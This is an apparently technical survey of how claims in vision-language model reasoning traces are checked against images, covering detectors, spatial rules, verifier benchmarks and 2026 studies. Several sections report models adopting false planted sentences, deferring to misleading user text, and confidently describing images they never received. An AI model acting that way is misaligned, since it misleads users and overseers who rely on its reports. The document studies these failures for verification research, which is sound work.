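Chart values take the most steps to check. For a claim about length at age 20, the verifier has to pick the right line from the legend, find age 20 on one axis, and read the length and its units from the other. If the gridlines are half a metre apart, it probably can't tell 2 metres from 2.05, so it has to allow a margin of error. Checking a claim that length doubles between two ages requires two readings, which a program can then divide.

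Claim 1 contains two statements: the image shows a mouth, and the mouth is at the tip of the snout. The photograph supports the first. To test the second, the verifier can ask a vision-language model, "Where on the head is the mouth?" The model should answer that the mouth is on the underside, behind the tip of the snout. A fish has only one mouth, so the photograph contradicts the claim.

This open question is safer than "Is the mouth at the tip of the snout?", because a model given the claim first may rely on the text instead of the image. If the photograph showed the fish from above, the mouth would be hidden and the verdict should be "unsupported", even though anyone familiar with sturgeon would know the claim is false.

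### One question or many

The simplest method is to give a vision-language model the image and the whole description and ask it to list any errors. This takes one call, and the model sees every statement in context. However, the model may skip a statement, and its list of errors doesn't show which statements it examined. The alternative is to ask a separate question about each statement, which covers them all but takes more calls.

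Asking a separate question about each claim can catch fewer errors than checking everything at once. *VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 149 AI-generated video clips in which people had recorded 304 failures to match the prompts. A vision-language model found 222 of these failures when it received the prompt and all the frames at once. An evaluator that asked the same model one yes-or-no question per claim found 164. About a third of the evaluator's questions were only about whether an object was present, and the answer to "Is there a vending machine?" can be yes even if the machine does the wrong thing.

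Splitting text into separate claims did help in *OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for checking descriptions of images, video and sound. On image descriptions, the system's macro F1 was 82.95 out of 100 with separate claims and 75.02 without them. It sends each claim to a tool or a group of models chosen for that type of claim, so its checks go beyond a single closed question. Asking only whether there is a mouth would miss the error in claim 1, because the correct answer is "yes".

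### Adding detectors and text readers

A vision-language model can misread an image when it checks a claim, just as the solver can when it writes one. Outside tools give the verifier a second source of evidence. In Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models*, a system called UNIHD chooses tools for each claim:

1. A vision-language model, either GPT-4V or Gemini, splits the description into claims.
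2. The model writes queries for the tools that might help with each claim, or "none" if a tool would not help.
3. The tools run in parallel. An object detector returns a box around each object it finds, a text reader transcribes any writing, and a web search looks up facts. For colours, positions and actions, the vision-language model itself answers a question.
4. The model receives the image, the claims and the tools' results, labels each claim as hallucinated or not, and explains its choice.

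For a claim about an athlete's uniform, UNIHD sends "athlete" and "uniform" to the detector and asks what colour the uniform is.

Chen and colleagues tested UNIHD on 400 image captions and answers to questions about images. They supplied the claims ready-made, so the scores do not reflect errors in splitting the text into claims. The table gives the macro F1 for individual claims.

| Method | GPT-4V | Gemini |
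|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no worked examples | 74.97 | 62.28 |
| Model alone, two worked examples | 79.08 | 74.74 |
| UNIHD, with tools | 81.63 | 77.39 |

Adding two worked examples to the prompt helped both models more than the tools did. With GPT-4V, UNIHD caught 85.3% of the hallucinated claims but also flagged 22.3% of the correct ones.

The tools helped most with checking statements about text in the image and facts about the world. They made little difference for statements about attributes, where the "tool" was the same model answering another question. In one failure, a tool returned wrong evidence and the model accepted it. In another, the evidence was right, but GPT-4V kept its original wrong verdict.

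OmniHallu uses a similar design with newer models. A detector checks whether objects are present, while three vision-language models vote on attributes, relations and events. GPT-5.2 then gives the final verdict based on the votes and the evidence. OmniHallu reaches a macro F1 of 82.95 on image descriptions, compared with 78.88 for UNIHD running on GPT-4.1.

However, most or all of that improvement may come from GPT-5.2. When Yang, Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the final verdict instead, OmniHallu scored 78.44, slightly below UNIHD. Averaged over all its tasks, the full system also cost about 12 cents and took 15 seconds per sample, compared with 2 cents and 3 seconds for a single call to GPT-4.1.

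Claims about relations were the hardest to check, and claims about objects were the easiest. Many of the errors on images involved small or partly hidden objects, or slight differences in an attribute. The researchers removed about 24% of the initial samples because their three annotators disagreed on them, so the benchmark probably leaves out many hard cases.

### Checking that an object is present

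Detectors also make mistakes about whether an object is present, the easiest type of claim to check. A match's score can change when the query goes from "boat" to "a photo of a boat", and a patch of background can score highly by chance. To address this, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) query the detector for the same object in four ways and check whether it finds the object in the same place each time (*Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*).

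Their method, SSAV, takes the best box for each of the four queries. It links two boxes if their overlap, the shared area divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.5. It then finds the largest linked group and calculates:

Semantic support = the mean of the four best scores

Spatial support = ρ × u × d

Final score = √(semantic support × spatial support)

Here ρ is the share of the four queries whose boxes belong to the group, and u is the average overlap among the group's boxes, set to 0.25 if there is only one. The last factor, d, measures how far the best box is ahead of the runner-up for the same query. It is 0.5 for a tie and approaches 1 as the lead grows.

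Suppose the claim is that the photograph shows a boat, and the four best scores average 0.31. If three of the boxes form a group with an average overlap of 0.8, and d is 0.7, spatial support is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the final score is 0.36. If the four boxes have the same average score but are all in different places, spatial support falls to 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.04, and the final score falls to 0.12.

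For yes-or-no questions, SSAV uses this score to adjust how strongly the original model leans towards "yes". In captions, it removes objects whose score is below a threshold.

Ren and colleagues tested SSAV on older models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B. SSAV raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 79.9% to 83.1% on yes-or-no questions about objects that often appear together. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.5% when the absent objects were chosen at random, which makes the questions easier.

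SSAV made a larger difference to captions. The share of LLaVA's 500 captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 49.4% to 32.8%. Removing the same number of objects at random reduced it only to 43.4%, so most of the improvement came from choosing the right objects to remove. But averaging the four detector scores, without checking the boxes' locations, reduced it almost as far, to 33.0%.

### When a detector finds nothing

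SSAV also removed mentions of real objects from the captions. It rejected 464 of 1,569 claims, but only 373 claims clearly named absent objects and another 38 were ambiguous, so at least 53 of the rejected claims named something that was in the photograph.

In another test, Ren and colleagues raised the weight of the detector's evidence relative to the model's own answer from 2 to 5, which reduced the share of objects present in the image that the system recognised from 84.9% to 72.1%. The detector can miss an object that is small or partly hidden, and several objects of the same kind can lead the four queries to different places.

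A detector's failure to find an object is weak evidence that the object is absent. Suppose, using invented rates, that a solver makes 1,000 claims that an object is in an image, and 900 are true. The detector finds 80% of the objects that are present and wrongly reports 5% of those that are absent.

| Result | Object present | Object absent | Chance that the object is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector finds it | 720 | 5 | 99% |
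| Detector finds nothing | 180 | 95 | 65% |

If a verifier rejected a claim whenever the detector found nothing, about two in three of its rejections would be wrong. If the detector found 99% of the objects present, it would miss only 9 of them, and a failed search would mean a 91% chance that the object was absent. Failing to find a sturgeon that should fill half the picture is therefore much better evidence of absence than failing to find a barbel.

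The verifier locates the mouth somewhere else, which rules out the position given in claim 1. This is stronger evidence against the claim than failing to find the mouth would be.

### Spatial relations

Once a detector has located two objects, a program can compare their positions. *Trace, Verify, and Correct* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons to check spatial statements in reasoning traces. A model first extracts each statement and records the step it came from. It splits compound statements, so "the lamp is to the right front of the vase" becomes one about left and right and another about distance from the camera.

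The program then applies fixed rules:

| Statement | Rule |
|---|---|
| A is to the left of B | The centre of A's box is further left |
| A is above B | The centre of A's box is higher |
| A is at the top left of the image | The centre of A's box falls in the top-left part of a three-by-three grid |
| A is near B | The distance between the centres, relative to the image size, is below a threshold |
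| A is in front of B | A second model estimates that A is closer to the camera |

For left and right, above and below, and depth, the program makes no firm decision if the two measurements are too close.

It also checks whether the visual evidence is reliable enough to use. If p is the estimated probability that an object is present, the reliability of that estimate is 2 × |p − 0.5|. The system requires a reliability of at least 0.75, so it treats an object as present when p is at least 0.875 and as absent when p is at most 0.125. If p is between those values, the system labels the statement "inconclusive".

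For positions, the system combines this figure, R₁, with two others. R₂ measures how clearly the detector located the object, and R₃ measures how stable the depth estimate is:

Overall reliability = R₁^α × R₂^β × R₃^γ, where α + β + γ = 1

R₃ is 1 if the statement is not about depth. The system confirms or rejects a position only if every object involved is present and has an overall reliability of at least 0.75. If the weights were equal, an object that was certainly present could pass this threshold even when two boxes tied for its location, because R₂ can reach 0.5 in a tie and the cube root of 0.5 is 0.79.

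If the system treats an object as absent, it marks any relation involving that object as contradicted, so a confident mistake by the detector can still cause a false alarm.

When the system finds a contradiction, it sends the evidence back to the original model, which revises its reasoning. Across three models and five benchmarks, average answer accuracy rose from 61.3% to 68.9%. Without the reliability checks, accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes, fell by 3.5 to 4.2 points. Asking the models to review their own reasoning without outside evidence improved one of the three and made the other two worse.

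The system's verdicts were weakest on contradicted statements. In a check against human labels on GQA, another set of questions about images, the system chose the correct verdict out of three 94.7% of the time. But its F1 score was 97.8 for supported statements and only 58.8 for contradicted ones. Most spatial statements in these traces were correct, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the system catches errors.

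Claim 1 would be difficult to check with these rules because they have no relation for "at the tip of". The closest is "near". Suppose the photograph is 1,000 pixels wide and 500 high, and the centres of the mouth and the snout's tip are 40 pixels apart in each direction. Their relative distance is √(0.04² + 0.08²) = 0.09, so the claim would pass with a threshold of 0.1. The rule for "below" would help only if the fish were upright. To check the parts of an animal, a verifier needs the body's orientation as well as the positions of the boxes.

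### Returning "unknown"

A verifier needs a verdict for cases where its tools fail. VeriPhy, the video checker, marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unknown. Before VeriPhy processes any frames, a language model turns the prompt into a list of claims and decides which checks each one needs. These include checks of presence, number, position, movement, text and the order of events.

Each tool then returns a measurement, an abstention with a reason, or an error. If blur or an obstruction prevents a tool from tracking a ball, the tool abstains. If it tracks the ball throughout and the ball never moves, it returns a measurement, which can contradict a claim that the ball rolls away. Tools that measure motion also abstain if the object fills less than 1% of the frame.

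When a claim needs several checks, VeriPhy combines their results with the same rule as *CREDENCE*. One contradiction overrides all other results, and a claim is supported only if every check supports it.

Suppose a claim is that a sturgeon has four barbels and is to the left of a boat. If the barbels are too blurred to count, the claim is contradicted when the fish is clearly to the right of the boat, and the verdict is unknown when the fish is to the left. VeriPhy handles technical failures, such as a tool crash, separately, by retrying and then excluding the clip from the evaluation if they persist.

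Counting can still produce a false measurement when the detector misses objects. VeriPhy counts objects in each frame and uses the most common number. If the detector finds three balls in four frames and nothing in the other six, the result is zero. VeriPhy records how much the count varied and how many frames it read, so a person can spot the problem. Counting was its weakest category, in which it found 18 of 37 recorded failures.

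It did much better on text, finding 21 of 25 failures. Xu, Zhu and colleagues use a dedicated text reader because a general model tends to correct misspellings as it reads. In one example, the general model transcribed "Stly your" as "Style your", the wording in the prompt, which hid the error. The text reader copied the letters as they appeared.

Overall, VeriPhy found 228 of the 304 failures, only six more than the single prompt. In 83 of those cases, a stronger model had overruled a verdict of "supported". VeriPhy's main advantage is that it records the evidence behind each verdict for a person to inspect.

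The researchers developed VeriPhy on the same clips they used to test it, so it may do worse on new ones. Every clip had at least one recorded failure, so the test could not measure how often VeriPhy flags a clip with no failures. Only 26% of its 871 findings matched a recorded failure, though some of the others may have been real problems that the annotators missed.

### Images in CaVe-VLM-CoT

CaVe-VLM-CoT uses the simplest method, a single call to the Verifier without a detector or text reader. The Verifier checks only for contradictions with the image, so it may pass an observation that the image neither confirms nor rules out, such as the position of a mouth that isn't visible.

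If the Verifier catches claim 1, its feedback goes to the Extractor, which searches for more text. The Solver then gets the same photograph. New text about sturgeon mouths might lead the Solver to correct the claim, but the feedback doesn't direct it to the relevant part of the image.

Rao and colleagues tried retrieving parts of images, using either a sliding window or a detector that proposes regions, but both methods made results worse, so the system cites whole images. They acknowledge that this gives image evidence weaker guarantees than text. A text citation leads to a short passage, but a reader checking an image citation has to search the whole image, which is easy if it shows one fish and much harder if it is a diagram with forty labels.

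The system also shrinks images to 224 by 224 pixels before any stage processes them. The paper does not measure the effect, but it probably makes small print unreadable. In a diagram 1,120 pixels wide, a letter 15 pixels wide would shrink to 3 pixels. If the Solver got the letter wrong, the Verifier would have little chance of catching the error, because it receives the same shrunken image.

The published scores do not show how well the Verifier checks images. Image-citation precision tests only the index. Rao and colleagues grade the Verifier's decisions by treating a trace as acceptable if its answer is right, its citation precision is at least 0.7 and its AIS score is above 0.5. None of these conditions tests whether an observation matches the image. If the sturgeon trace had better text citations, it could meet all three even though claim 1 is wrong. A Verifier that correctly rejected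 the trace because of claim 1 would then be marked as mistaken.

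## How reliably models check statements against an image

To reject claim 1, a verifier has to see that the sturgeon's mouth is on the underside of its head, and then rely on that observation over the solver's sentence. Several studies from 2026 test these two abilities separately. Vision-language models often see the relevant detail but still accept a statement that contradicts it.

### False statements in a model's own thinking

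In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested whether models use an image to correct errors in the reasoning they write before answering. The researchers wrote the first sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue, with the image still available. In one case, the model had to name the colour of a tennis player's shorts, which are black in the photograph, but the planted sentence described them as blue.

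The test has 3,000 questions, with 1,000 each on natural scenes, charts, and math problems turned into page images. Lyu and colleagues gave it to ten open-weight models. For each model, they included only the questions it answered correctly both without a planted sentence and with a true one. They counted a model as recovering if it still answered correctly after a false sentence, and as adopting the falsehood if it gave the answer that sentence implied.

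| Mean of ten models | Natural scenes | Charts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after a neutral sentence | 94.3% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| Recovered after a false sentence | 49.8% | 69.1% | 77.6% |
| Adopted the false sentence | 46.0% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Recovered, image as evidence (paired items) | 50% | 69% | 78% |
| Recovered, text as evidence (paired items) | 86% | 79% | 87% |

The neutral sentence, a promise to examine the image carefully, did little harm, so the drop comes from the false content and not from the interference with the thinking. On natural scenes, recovery ranged from 84.0% for Gemma-4-26B down to 16.2% for ERNIE-4.5-VL. Even when a model had given the right answer a probability of at least 0.99 beforehand, it recovered only 47.5% of the time on average, so poor perception of the image doesn't explain these results.

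The last two rows of the table compare the same questions with different evidence. For natural scenes, Lyu and colleagues replaced the photograph with a written description that gave the true colour among other details. Nine of the ten models recovered more often with the description, while Qwen3.6-35B did better with images. Some descriptions left out the fact in question, so the researchers added a clause stating it, which may have made the text too easy. Among descriptions that needed no addition, the gap between text and images was still 30.5 percentage points.

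Charts and mathematics probably gave better results because a false number conflicts with other numbers on the page or leads to an odd answer. The color of a pair of shorts offers no such clue, because blue is as plausible as black. Claim 1 is more like the shorts example, since many fish do have a mouth at the tip of the snout and the claim would not make anything else in the trace look strange.

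Larger models recovered more often, but the improvement was uneven. On natural scenes, Qwen3.5 models recovered 14% of the time with 2 billion parameters, 37% with either 4 or 9 billion, and 50% with 35 billion, of which the model uses about 3 billion at a time. When the evidence was text, the 4-billion-parameter model recovered 89% of the time.

### Looking without checking

Lyu and colleagues tested whether models adopt the false sentence because it makes them stop attending to the picture. In four of the models, they measured attention, the weights that control how much each part of the input affects the next word. When models adopted the false sentence, their attention to the image was at least 74% as high as when they recovered, and in nine of twelve combinations of model and question type there was no clear difference. In two models, attention was 1.5 and 3.9 times as dense on the object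 in question as on the rest of the picture, even while they gave the wrong answer about it.

The models seldom questioned the planted sentence in writing. Two language models labelled a sample of 3,000 traces. Among the traces that ended in the false answer, one labeller found the conflict mentioned in 2.4% and the other in 7.3%. When the models recovered, they usually used the true fact without mentioning the planted one. A reader therefore can't tell from the absence of a correction whether the model checked anything.

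Adding "Looking at the image" before the false sentence made recovery less likely. For Qwen3-VL-30B, the recovery rate on natural scenes fell from 64% to 41%. CaVe-VLM-CoT's Solver writes observations of this kind in the opening block of its trace, so a misreading there can affect all the reasoning that follows.

Lyu and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Attention steering made the model weight the image more heavily. On two models, recovery changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, which fits the finding that the models were already looking.
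- A cue after the planted sentence, "Let me check this condition against the image", raised recovery on natural scenes for all ten models, by 2 to 15 points. On charts it helped ERNIE-4.5-VL by 29.5 points and set Qwen3.6-35B back by 14.5.
- Fine-tuning trained two models on examples in which the thinking corrects a false sentence. InternVL3.5-8B's recovery across all three kinds of question rose from 61.1% to 88.4%, and MiMo-VL-7B's from 70.3% to 85.2%.

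The cue also made some correct answers wrong. When the planted sentence was true, Qwen3.6-35B kept its correct answer on only 79.6% of the chart questions. In one of the failures, it confirmed the sentence against the chart and then answered "True", although the question asked for the difference between two values. That mistake would not matter in a verifier, which only has to return a verdict.

Extra practice does not fully explain the gains from fine-tuning, because InternVL3.5-8B reached only 69.6% after training on the same questions with true sentences. Fine-tuning also raised recovery from 43.8% to 87.3% with the "Looking at the image" wording, which the training examples had not included. The test questions were new but came from the same three collections, so performance on other kinds of image is unknown.

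### From self-checking to a separate verifier

In the experiment, the model was continuing its own reasoning and had not been asked to judge the planted sentence. A separate verifier starts afresh, with the claim in its prompt and instructions to test it, so these recovery rates are not error rates for a verifier.

One of Lyu and colleagues' experiments comes closer to this arrangement. They moved the false sentence out of the thinking and into the user's prompt, which had opposite effects on different models:

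| Recovery on natural scenes | False sentence in the thinking | False sentence in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 17% | 64% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 15% | 62% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48% | 24% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 84% | 37% |

Gemma-4-26B was the best of the ten models at correcting its own thinking, but it deferred to the user more than half the time. So an operator can't choose a verifier by how well a model corrects itself. Even in this test, though, the model's task was to answer the question, and a user's statement carries some presumption of truth. A verifier's prompt can present the claim as unproven.

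Models can check an image much more accurately when a user explicitly asks them to. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let a model reason about one image, then swapped in a similar image with a different correct answer. They also added a line to the model's reasoning saying it would look again. The largest model they tested, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it saw the new image from the start, but only 34.1% after the swap, mostly because it kept relying on the old image. When they replaced the added line with a new user message asking the model to look again, accuracy rose to 85.4%, even though the old reasoning was still in the conversation.

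Shi and colleagues also found that the user's request greatly increased attention to the image, while the model's own promise hardly did. This seems to conflict with the failure of attention steering. Perhaps the request changes what the model does with the image, and the extra attention is a side effect.

A fresh call does not remove the problem entirely. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes two ways separate judges overlook visual errors. Some misperceive the image, and *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, shows that such weaknesses persist. Others answer correctly when asked about the image directly, but accept a plausible response that contradicts it. The judges reliably rejected a response with a visual error only when its written reasoning was also faulty. Claim 1 would be hard for them because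 the solver's response is well written and reaches the right answer. An object detector avoids this fault because it does not take the response as input.

### Newer closed models as verifiers

Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested closed models. Shi and colleagues explain that their test replaces the image partway through a response, which closed models do not support. It is therefore unknown how often the newest commercial models would adopt a false sentence in their own thinking. There is better evidence on how these models perform as separate verifiers.

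In *SciTrue*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eleven models judge claims from scientific papers against a table or figure, and later added GPT-5.6 Sol. Most claims appeared twice, once with the original table or figure, which supports the claim, and once with an altered copy meant to refute it. The models judged each case separately, and a pair counted as correct only if both verdicts were right.

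| Model | Macro F1 | Both verdicts right | Accuracy on tables | Accuracy on figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.3 | 74.4% | 87.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5 | 70.2% | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5 | 69.9% | 85.5% | 83.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B (open) | 84.5 | 69.9% | 87.3% | 79.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.9 | 67.6% | 86.3% | 77.4% |

Even Claude Fable 5 got at least one verdict wrong in a quarter of the pairs. The best open model matched GPT-5.5 overall but did worse on figures. Tables were easier partly because the models also received the tables' contents as text.

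Bao and colleagues report a much higher figure, about 98%, on the competition's official test. A program paired the cases that had the same claim and marked the one with the stronger score in each pair as supported. This method relies on knowing that exactly one of the two is supported. The verifier of a reasoning trace has one photograph and no altered version to compare it with, so the single-claim results are the relevant ones.

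A similar comparison may still be useful for a verifier, which could choose the statement that better fits the photograph, such as "the mouth is at the tip of the snout" or "the mouth is on the underside". Bao and colleagues instead compared two images for one claim. The verifier should make the comparison in both orders, because when Claude Opus 4.8 had to choose between two images, its accuracy was 97% with the right one first and 82% with the right one second.

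The models accepted unsupported statements more often than they rejected supported ones. A combination of three models gave both members of a pair the same verdict in 96 of 352 pairs, and in 65 of those it called both supported.

Bao and colleagues attribute most of the errors that remain after pairing to changes that no model could detect from the image, such as swapped labels in a chart's legend. This is only partly convincing, because if the new legend makes a claim about a named curve false, a model can discover this by reading the chart, without knowing that it was altered. However, some of the labels in the data were wrong, and the organisers agreed to remove the clearest cases, so the models are probably somewhat better than their scores.

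### False text beside the image

A verifier usually receives the solver's text and the image in the same call. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) studied what happens when text and image conflict. They use the term "contextual sycophancy" for the failure in which text supplied with an image, such as a caption or a retrieved passage, overrides what the image shows.

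The hardest part of their test has 499 pictures of unusual scenes. For each picture, a language model wrote a question and a false sentence describing what people would normally expect to see. Claim 1 is similar, because a reader who knows little about sturgeon would expect the mouth to be at the front.

Lai and Huang compared giving the model everything at once with splitting the task into two calls. The model describes the image in the first call, then weighs that description against the text and answers in the second. They ran the two-call version both with and without the false text in the first call. They measured accuracy, giving half marks for partly correct answers.

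| Model | Image only | Image and false text together | Two calls, text in both | Two calls, text only in the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 56.3% | 66.7% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |

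False text sharply lowered GPT-5.1's score when it was given with the image, and leaving it out of the first call raised the score by another 20.5 points. Contamination alone doesn't explain the other models' results. Five of the six scored higher with false text than with no text, perhaps because it directed them to the right part of the scene. Kimi-K2.5 did worse when the text was withheld, and Qwen3-Instruct did best with everything in one call.

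The result also depends on which model wrote the false text. Gemini wrote the sentences used for the table. When GPT-4o rewrote them for 100 of the unusual pictures, GPT-5.1 was 68.0% accurate with image and text together, so the 7.9% doesn't measure how easily text misleads it in general. Using two calls was still more accurate, at 85.0%.

The prompt for the last call tells the model to prefer the description over the text when the two conflict and the description is confident. The text is always false in these cases, so the rule was unlikely to fail. It is still a reasonable rule for checking image claims, because the photograph is the evidence and the solver's sentence is the claim being checked. The open-ended question about where the mouth is should therefore go in a separate call, without the claim or the rest of the trace. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge assistance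 to visually impaired people, gives some support for this. It found that current judges are unreliable, and that a procedure that included explicitly extracting the visual evidence improved their diagnoses.

### Irrelevant images

An image can also interfere with a model's judgment about text. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIST, a test with 200 sentences containing phrases such as "kick the bucket". Thirteen vision-language models had to label how literal or figurative each phrase was. They received each sentence without an image, with an image of the meaning it used, and with an image of the opposite meaning. The prompt told them to ignore the image and use only the sentence.

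Adding the matching image changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding the misleading one changed 19.4%. Keeping the image but deleting the instruction to ignore it changed 11.6%. When the two images led to different labels, the difference was in the direction of the meaning shown only 37% of the time.

Individual verdicts changed, but the changes cancelled out, so overall agreement with human labels stayed at about 54% in all three conditions. An operator who tracked only average accuracy would have seen no effect.

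Four of the thirteen models were closed, and the effect was smaller on the best of these, GPT-5.2. The images changed 10.0% and 9.1% of its labels, while deleting the instruction changed 7.7%. Omar and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes where they could, so models that reason before answering may change fewer labels. The task is also subtle, and people agreed only moderately on it. Images should be less likely to change a model's label for a clear contradiction, like the one between claim 3 and Text 4.

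CaVe-VLM-CoT does its checking in a single call, so the Verifier has the sturgeon photograph in its input when it compares claim 3 with Text 4. Running the text checks in a second call without the photograph would remove the risk that the photograph influences them.

### Missing and mistaken images

An image can also fail to reach the model. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without supplying any. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With the kind of extra instructions that evaluations often use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The descriptions included number plates and medical diagnoses.

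A model can answer correctly without seeing the image, either by luck or by inference from the question. On six standard benchmarks, four closed models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy with the images removed. A verifier that never received the sturgeon photograph might still reject claim 1 because its training covered where a sturgeon's mouth is, and the rejection would look like a successful check. Code should therefore confirm that the request contained a readable image, because a range test on the index does not check this.

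Code can't easily tell whether an image is the right one for a question. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models with black images, images from an unrelated field, and wrong images of the right kind, such as a different chest X-ray. By the paper's main measure, the models answered as if the image supported the question in 45% to 88% of cases.

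That measure came from another model, GPT-5.5, which read each response along with a caption of the image. Ahmed and colleagues tested this judge against human labels on 420 responses. They did the same for a judge that read only the response, a method taken from Asadi and colleagues.

| Judge | Share of people's positives that it flagged | Share of its flags that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
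| GPT-5.5, with image captions | 95.7% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, response only | 96.1% | 48.3% |

Both judges raised many false alarms, unlike in Bao and colleagues' test, where the lean was towards acceptance. On the audited responses, people would have counted only about 63% as many cases as GPT-5.5 did, and half as many as GPT-4o-mini. The published rates are therefore probably too high, though the correction need not be the same for every model. It also may not apply to Asadi and colleagues' results, because the response-only judge counts any confident answer about a wrong image as a failure, and their test had no image. The two annotators also found some cases hard, disagreeing on 46 of 140 responses to a wrong image of the right kind, but on only 13 of 140 responses to a black image.

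Ahmed and colleagues then trained models to decline when the image was blank or wrong. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, unsupported answers fell from 74% to 0.4% on black images and from 24% to 3.5% on unrelated ones. On wrong images of the right kind, they fell only from 38% to 24%. The trained model also declined to answer on 14.8% of valid images, up from 2.6%. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning the same model only on valid images raised its overall rate of unsupported answers from 45% to 96%. Training data for a verifier should therefore include images that don't match the claims.

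An operator can test whether a verifier uses its images by comparing its verdicts with and without them, much as *Mirage Probes* (2026) does for answers. Editing the image so that a true claim becomes false gives results that are harder to interpret. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) notes that an unchanged verdict can mean either that the judge ignored the image or that it used the image but missed the edit. The paper also measures how often a judge catches a false statement paired with the original image. If a verifier rejects "the mouth is at the tip of the snout" far more often with the photograph than without it, the photograph is affecting its verdicts.

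## How accurate the checkers are, and how far their scores can be trusted

Tests of image checking are hard to compare because they use different data and measures. Text checkers have a shared benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, whose test set has 29,320 claims from 11 older data sets. Each claim comes with a source document and a human label of "supported" or "unsupported". The benchmark's leaderboard, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, defines the task as checking whether the supplied text logically supports the claim.

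The leaderboard calculates balanced accuracy on each data set and averages the 11 results. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A checker that accepts every claim scores 50%. Hobbs and Hinson compared the scores of their own system, GauntletScore, with those on the leaderboard in mid-November 2026. The table shows the six highest averages and the results for four of the data sets.

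| System | Average of 11 | REVEAL (reasoning steps) | RAGTruth (answers from retrieved text) | AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 90.6 | 87.8 | 76.5 | 60.0 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 67.6 | 60.4 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 89.6 | 87.3 | 67.3 | 59.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 90.3 | 89.0 | 65.5 | 60.6 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 90.9 | 87.0 | 67.2 | 59.9 |
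| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 91.6 | 89.2 | 63.9 | 60.2 |

The differences between these averages are too small to rank the systems. GauntletScore's 95% confidence interval runs from 78.5 to 80.5, which includes nearly all the other averages in the table. The differences between data sets are much larger. All six systems do well on REVEAL, the data set closest to a reasoning trace, but on ExpertQA they score only about ten points higher than accepting every claim would.

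Every data set has the same weight in the average, although RAGTruth has 16,371 claims and the smallest, WiCE, has 358. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims. Catching one more of them adds 0.08 points to a system's overall average, which is more than GauntletScore's lead of 0.06 points over nimble-v4-max.

Smaller tests are even less stable. Do Rosario and Atef took 45 claims from the development portion of each of the benchmark's 11 data sets. The same version of Jev that scores 78.7% on the leaderboard scored 73.3% on their sample. The different claims and wording of the request may explain part of the gap, but one data set had only four unsupported claims, so changing the verdict on one of them would move the average by more than a point. Running Jev again on the same 495 claims changed its score by 0.8 points.

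### Equal scores, different errors

Hobbs and Hinson also tested GauntletScore's two decision models, Readers A and B, and its general model, Reader C, separately on a sample of 2,992 claims.

| System | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Reader C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| Reader A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
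| Reader B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |

Readers A and C are within a percentage point of each other in balanced accuracy, but Reader A accepts about 32 of every 100 unsupported claims and Reader C about 20. However, Reader C rejects twice as many supported claims as Reader A.

Do Rosario and Atef, whose company sells claim verification, found the same pattern when they compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra. Jev scored 73.3% and Astra 73.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Jev's plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, was higher, at 79.8% to Astra's 78.4%. Annotators had marked 60% of the claims as supported, so plain accuracy favoured the model that accepted more claims.

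Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) had several models judge 2,675 complete responses from RAGTruth in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*. Perplexity's Decider and the general model GPT-6 Sol tied at 82.7%.

| Model | Sound responses flagged | Bad responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Decider | 3.2% | 31.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 28.8% | 5.9% |

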